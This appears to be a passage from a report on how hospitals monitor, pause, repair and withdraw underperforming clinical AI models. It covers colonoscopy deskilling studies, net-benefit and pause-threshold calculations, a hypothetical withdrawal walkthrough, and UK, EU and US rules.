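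*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors in Norway performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
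|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a loss as large as the one in Poland is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The estimate for the inexperienced group is less certain because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the removal.

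The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and may have paid less attention when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had to get used to working without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after AI is removed. They averaged their results over the whole period without AI, so they could have missed a dip in performance in the first few weeks.

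## How should an unreliable model be withdrawn?

A hospital can switch off most AI tools in minutes, but withdrawing one safely takes longer because someone has to take over its work and trace the patients it failed. Depending on what has gone wrong and what else is available, pausing the model, repairing it or keeping it for some patients may be better than removing it permanently.

### Six options

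Norton and Chambers' four types of de-implementation all apply to AI. With software, a hospital can also pause the model or recalibrate it.

| Action | What the hospital does | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Retires the model for good | The model is worse than no tool and nobody can repair it |
| Replace | Switches to another model or an earlier version | A tested alternative works better |
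| Reduce | Shows fewer alerts, usually by raising the threshold | The highest scores are still reliable |
| Restrict | Limits the model to some patients, wards or users | It still works for an identifiable group |
| Pause | Hides the output while somebody investigates | The hospital suspects a fault but doesn't know the cause |
| Recalibrate | Corrects the predicted risks | The model still ranks patients well |

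The right repair depends on the cause. If patients have become sicker and the model underestimates everyone's risk, recalibration may be enough. If a laboratory has started to report a blood test in a different unit, the hospital should fix the data feed, because recalibration would leave the model's inputs in the wrong unit.

Pausing a model's alerts can also produce evidence about the model, whereas a hospital that stops giving a drug learns nothing more about what the drug would have done. If the model keeps running in the background, in what is called a silent run, analysts can see how well it predicts outcomes that its alerts no longer influence.

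An earlier version of the model is often the quickest replacement. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations, advises hospitals to keep written instructions for returning to an earlier version. It also recommends a shortened retest of that version, because one that passed two years ago may not suit today's data. Sometimes a hospital has no choice about replacement, because its supplier's product relies on another company's language model and that company can retire the model without the supplier's agreement.

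### Where de-implementation frameworks fit, and where they strain

Most research on de-implementation deals with clinicians who have to give up a habit. An AI alert ends as soon as an administrator turns it off, but the habits that staff built around it remain. Nurses may have learned to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, which becomes dangerous once the alerts have stopped.

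Helfrich and colleagues' distinction between unlearning a practice and substituting another for it is useful when withdrawing a model. A scheduled check that appears in the patient's record doesn't rely on each nurse remembering the change during a busy shift, as an email would.

Staffing can be harder to restore than habits. In the Swedish mammography trial, reading workload fell by 44%. A screening programme that had cut its staff to match would need about 79% more reading time to go back to having two radiologists read every mammogram. The research on deskilling is mixed, but it is another reason for hospitals to check that staff can still do the work without the model.

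Contracts and linked systems also remain after the model is switched off. The hospital may still be paying for a licence, or may have promised the supplier a certain number of users. The model's score may feed a bed-management screen or a rule that calls the rapid response team. If the screen keeps showing each patient's last score, staff could act on a number that is several days old.

The frameworks fit AI tools least well where they rely on strong published evidence. A large randomised trial supported the case against tight glucose control, whereas the evidence against an AI tool may be a month of one hospital's records. The same model may still work well at another hospital, so a national instruction to stop using it could be wrong for some sites.

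Under the Choosing Wisely framework, a health service should also study barriers before it designs a programme. A hospital with a dangerous alert can't wait for that, but it could do the study while a tool is paused or before a planned withdrawal. It might find, for example, that doctors who lose an AI scribe intend to use an unapproved one on their phones.

### Is the model still better than no tool?

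Sensitivity and positive predictive value can't settle this question separately, because a model may find more patients while also raising more false alarms. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

net benefit = correct flags per patient − false flags per patient × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. If clinicians would check at most ten patients to find one who is deteriorating, p is 10%. Then p ÷ (1 − p) is one-ninth, so nine false flags cancel out one correct flag.

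At launch, the model in the hypothetical hospital produced 40 correct flags and 95 false ones per 1,000 admissions. Its net benefit was 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 9, or 0.029, which is equivalent to 29 correct flags per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. Suppose the model later produces 25 correct flags and 240 false ones per 1,000 admissions. The table compares this later performance with alternatives, including an older warning score that the hospital could bring back.

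| Per 1,000 admissions | Correct flags | False flags | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at launch | 40 | 95 | 0.029 |
| Model now | 25 | 240 | −0.002 |
| Model now, medical wards only | 20 | 60 | 0.013 |
| Older warning score | 30 | 120 | 0.017 |
| No tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking every patient | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |

The model is now slightly worse than no tool. Restricting it to the medical wards would make it useful again, because the surgical wards produce 180 of the false flags and only five of the correct ones. But anyone who compares enough wards will find one where a bad model seems to work, so the hospital should confirm the result on later patients. In this example, the older score is still the better choice.

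The answer depends on p. If clinicians thought it worth checking 20 patients to find one, p would be 5%, and the model's current net benefit would be 0.012. A model is better than no tool only while its positive predictive value is higher than p, and this model's has fallen to 9.4%, just below the 10% limit. Someone who wanted to keep the model could argue for a lower p, so clinicians should agree on p before launch, along with the other stopping conditions.

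If the new figures come from only 1,000 admissions, the 95% confidence interval for the net benefit runs from about −0.012 to 0.009, so the hospital can't be sure that the model is worse than no tool. But it can be fairly confident that the model has deteriorated since launch, which is a good reason to compare it with the older score.

Successful treatment distorts net benefit, as it does other measures of accuracy. If staff prevented 20 of the 40 deteriorations that the model correctly predicted at launch, the model's apparent net benefit would be only 0.007. The calculation also counts patients whom nurses would have noticed without the model as part of its benefit.

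Net benefit doesn't suit AI scribes because they don't flag patients. A hospital would instead have to weigh the serious errors that remain in signed notes against the time doctors save.

### When to pause on suspicion

A hospital that suspects a fault can err by pausing a sound model or by leaving a faulty one running while it waits for proof. If the first mistake causes A units of harm per 1,000 admissions and the second causes B, pausing does less harm on average when the probability that the model is faulty is higher than A ÷ (A + B).

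The harm from pausing a sound model or running a failed one depends heavily on the fallback. If the hospital has no fallback, pausing a sound model loses the equivalent of 29.4 correct flags per 1,000 admissions. Leaving a failed model running loses only 1.7, because it is barely worse than having no model. The hospital should then pause the model only if it is about 95% sure that the model has failed.

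If the hospital can return to the older warning score, pausing a sound model carries a loss of 12.8 and leaving a failed one running carries a loss of 18.3. The hospital should therefore pause the model once the probability that it has failed passes 41%. Without a good fallback, it would need much stronger evidence to justify pausing.

A single warning from a monitoring system may be about that strong. Suppose a hospital group runs 2,000 tests on its models, and a model has failed in 100 of them. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the tests give 80 real warnings and 95 false ones, so about 46% of the warnings are real. That is enough to justify a pause if the hospital can use the older score. If it has no fallback, it should leave the model on and quickly collect more data.

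Hospitals should switch off a tool at a lower probability of a fault if it can injure patients directly. Suppose an insulin-dosing tool prevents serious harm to five patients per 1,000 when it works properly, but seriously harms 50 per 1,000 when it is faulty. The hospital should switch it off if the probability of a fault is higher than 9%, without waiting for proof.

A check for missing values or wrong units might take two days, during which a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would admit about 67 patients. If the hospital used the older score during the check, it would miss less than one correct flag by pausing a sound model. Statistical proof of even a large fall in sensitivity would take much longer, and a small ward that needs seven months to get it can't reasonably wait that long before pausing the model.

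These calculations leave out some drawbacks of pausing. Staff may stop trusting a tool that is paused every few weeks, and each switch between routines creates a chance of error. The probabilities are also rough guesses, but a hospital can still use the method to check whether its decision depends on the exact figures. With the insulin tool, probabilities of 20% and 60% lead to the same decision.

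### A withdrawal, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical model got worse because the laboratory changed the unit of one blood test, and nobody noticed for two months.

The withdrawal starts with a trigger. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team installing a tool set safety thresholds before launch and decide what to do if the tool crosses them. In this case, the hospital might have promised to pause the model if its positive predictive value fell below 15% in any month. Some triggers, such as impossible input values, a warning from the supplier or a serious injury, should need no statistics. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests contracts that require suppliers to report incidents within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity.

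Someone needs the authority to stop the tool. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to name the person accountable for the final safety decision on each tool, and to reassign the role when that person leaves. An on-call manager should also be able to pause the tool until the responsible committee meets, because a model can fail on a Saturday night and a mistaken pause is usually easy to reverse.

Restarting the tool should require more people to agree than stopping it. Joyce and colleagues place the champion on the team that deploys the tool, and recommend a separate oversight team that shares as few members with it as possible. The oversight team is the better judge of whether the tool is fit to use again.

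Some tools may have no committee clearly responsible for withdrawing them. Liao and colleagues report that UW Health's AI committee does not necessarily oversee AI in an approved medical device that the hospital can't modify and whose performance is already well known. A hospital with a similar rule needs to decide who can take such a device out of use.

Fallback care should be in place before the alerts stop, unless the alerts are so dangerous that waiting for it would be worse than having no fallback. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to prepare a substitute workflow before launch. Here, the hospital brings back the older warning score and schedules extra checks. Returning to an earlier version of the model would not help, because that version would receive the same wrong units. Technical staff also record the model's version and settings and keep its logs for the investigation.

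Staff then need a clear message that the alerts are off and that a missing alert does not mean a patient is well. The alert panel should show that the tool is off, because staff could otherwise take an empty panel to mean that no patient needs attention. The message should also reach agency nurses, night staff and any department whose screens display the score.

The hospital next has to find the patients the fault may have harmed. It admitted 2,000 people in the two months, and 50 deteriorated without an alert. At the model's original sensitivity, about 20 would have deteriorated without one, so there were about 30 extra cases. To identify them, analysts convert the blood results to the correct unit, rerun the model on the stored data and list the patients it would have flagged. Clinicians then read those patients' records to judge whether earlier treatment could have made a difference.

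The reviewers should also sample the 480 patients whom the model wrongly flagged, because some may have had unnecessary tests or treatment. Patients who were harmed should be told directly. Writing to all 2,000 patients would be harder to justify, since most were unaffected and the letter could frighten them.

The hospital carries out a safety check before it either restores the model or removes it for good. If the repair works, the hospital first agrees what result would end the pause, then tests the model on new patients, and monitors it closely after its return. The pause also needs a deadline, or the tool could stay off for a year because nobody has decided what to do with it.

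If the hospital removes the model, it has to disconnect the linked systems and cancel the supplier's access. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also wants suppliers to certify that they have destroyed the hospital's data and any model that contains it. The hospital should finish reviewing past patients first, or it may lose the evidence it needs to identify them.

A few months later, an auditor should check the logs for alerts that still reached staff, and patients' records for the checks that were meant to replace them. Asking managers is not enough, because intensive care units have been wrong about their own glucose control. The rate of deterioration without a warning would show whether the fallback is working. The tool's settings should also be checked after each software update, because an update might switch an alert back on. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates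 can reset security settings to their defaults.

### What British guidance asks for

The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices in Great Britain, publishes guidance for organisations that adopt digital health technologies. Its *Planning for managing legacy systems and decommissioning digital healthcare technologies* describes planning for removal as essential but not legally required. It tells hospitals to make the plan with the supplier during procurement, before they start to use the technology.

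Hospitals in England and Wales assess a withdrawal plan against section 7.4 of DCB0160, an NHS standard for managing clinical risk when using health software. They have to consider how to manage the risks of removal, what will replace the technology and how to move the data. They also issue a clinical safety case report, which sets out the evidence that the removal will be safe.

Under the guidance, hospitals should weigh the risks of keeping a technology against the risks of removing it, with particular attention to products that suppliers no longer support. The supplier no longer monitors the safety of such a product or updates it when the patient population changes, and the hospital may become liable for its use. If an AI model can drift, the hospital therefore has a strong reason to stop using it before support ends. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends contracts that give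 the hospital at least 12 to 18 months' notice of the end of support.

This guidance suits a planned retirement better than an emergency. It covers moving data at length, but not who may stop a dangerous tool at night or how to find patients the tool has already harmed.

### The European Union's AI Act

European law will set a stricter rule for high-risk AI. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires hospitals that use high-risk systems, as "deployers", to monitor them and to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If a hospital has reason to think that normal use of a system may present a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities.

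The duty to suspend does not depend on proof. The article does not mention the benefit that patients lose during a suspension, although another part of the Act defines "risk" in a way that leaves room for interpretation. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises suspending a system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of continued operation, which is closer to the calculation above. Under the Act, a European hospital might therefore have to suspend a model that the calculation would favor keeping in use. With a good fallback, patients would lose less benefit during the suspension.

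Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a review of past patients. If a model started failing nine months ago and the hospital kept logs only for the minimum period, it would have lost the first three months of evidence.

Hospitals do not have to follow these rules yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI medical devices belong to the second group.

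The rules for medical devices could still change. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of medical device law, but the vote did not change the law. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, so they have an interest in the outcome.

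### Recalls and guidance in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer usually decides to recall a faulty medical device, although the Food and Drug Administration can order a recall. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, rather than a removal, so a hospital may receive a recall notice for an AI tool and keep using it after installing the new version. The hospital should still retest the tool, because the correction may change how well it works on local patients.

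Federal rules (21 CFR Part 803) also require hospitals to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to it, and to report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The Health Sector Coordinating Council includes these rules in its steps for handling AI incidents. Because the rules concern individual events, a gradual fall in a model's sensitivity could go unreported if nobody connects it with a particular patient.

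Many AI tools are outside this system. Joyce and colleagues note that the FDA has no authority over many administrative and documentation tools, and that some face no federal regulation. If an AI scribe starts to omit symptoms, the hospital may have to rely on its contract to require the supplier to warn it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide is voluntary and excludes models that hospitals build themselves.

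In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. This guidance is also voluntary. Joyce and colleagues report that it counts unsafe recommendations, worsening performance and near misses as patient safety events. A hospital that follows it can therefore investigate a deteriorating model as a safety problem before anyone is hurt.

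Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They suggest legal protection for organisations that share information about AI safety events. Without that protection, a hospital that withdraws a faulty model may fear being sued if it tells other hospitals why, even though some of them may use the same model.
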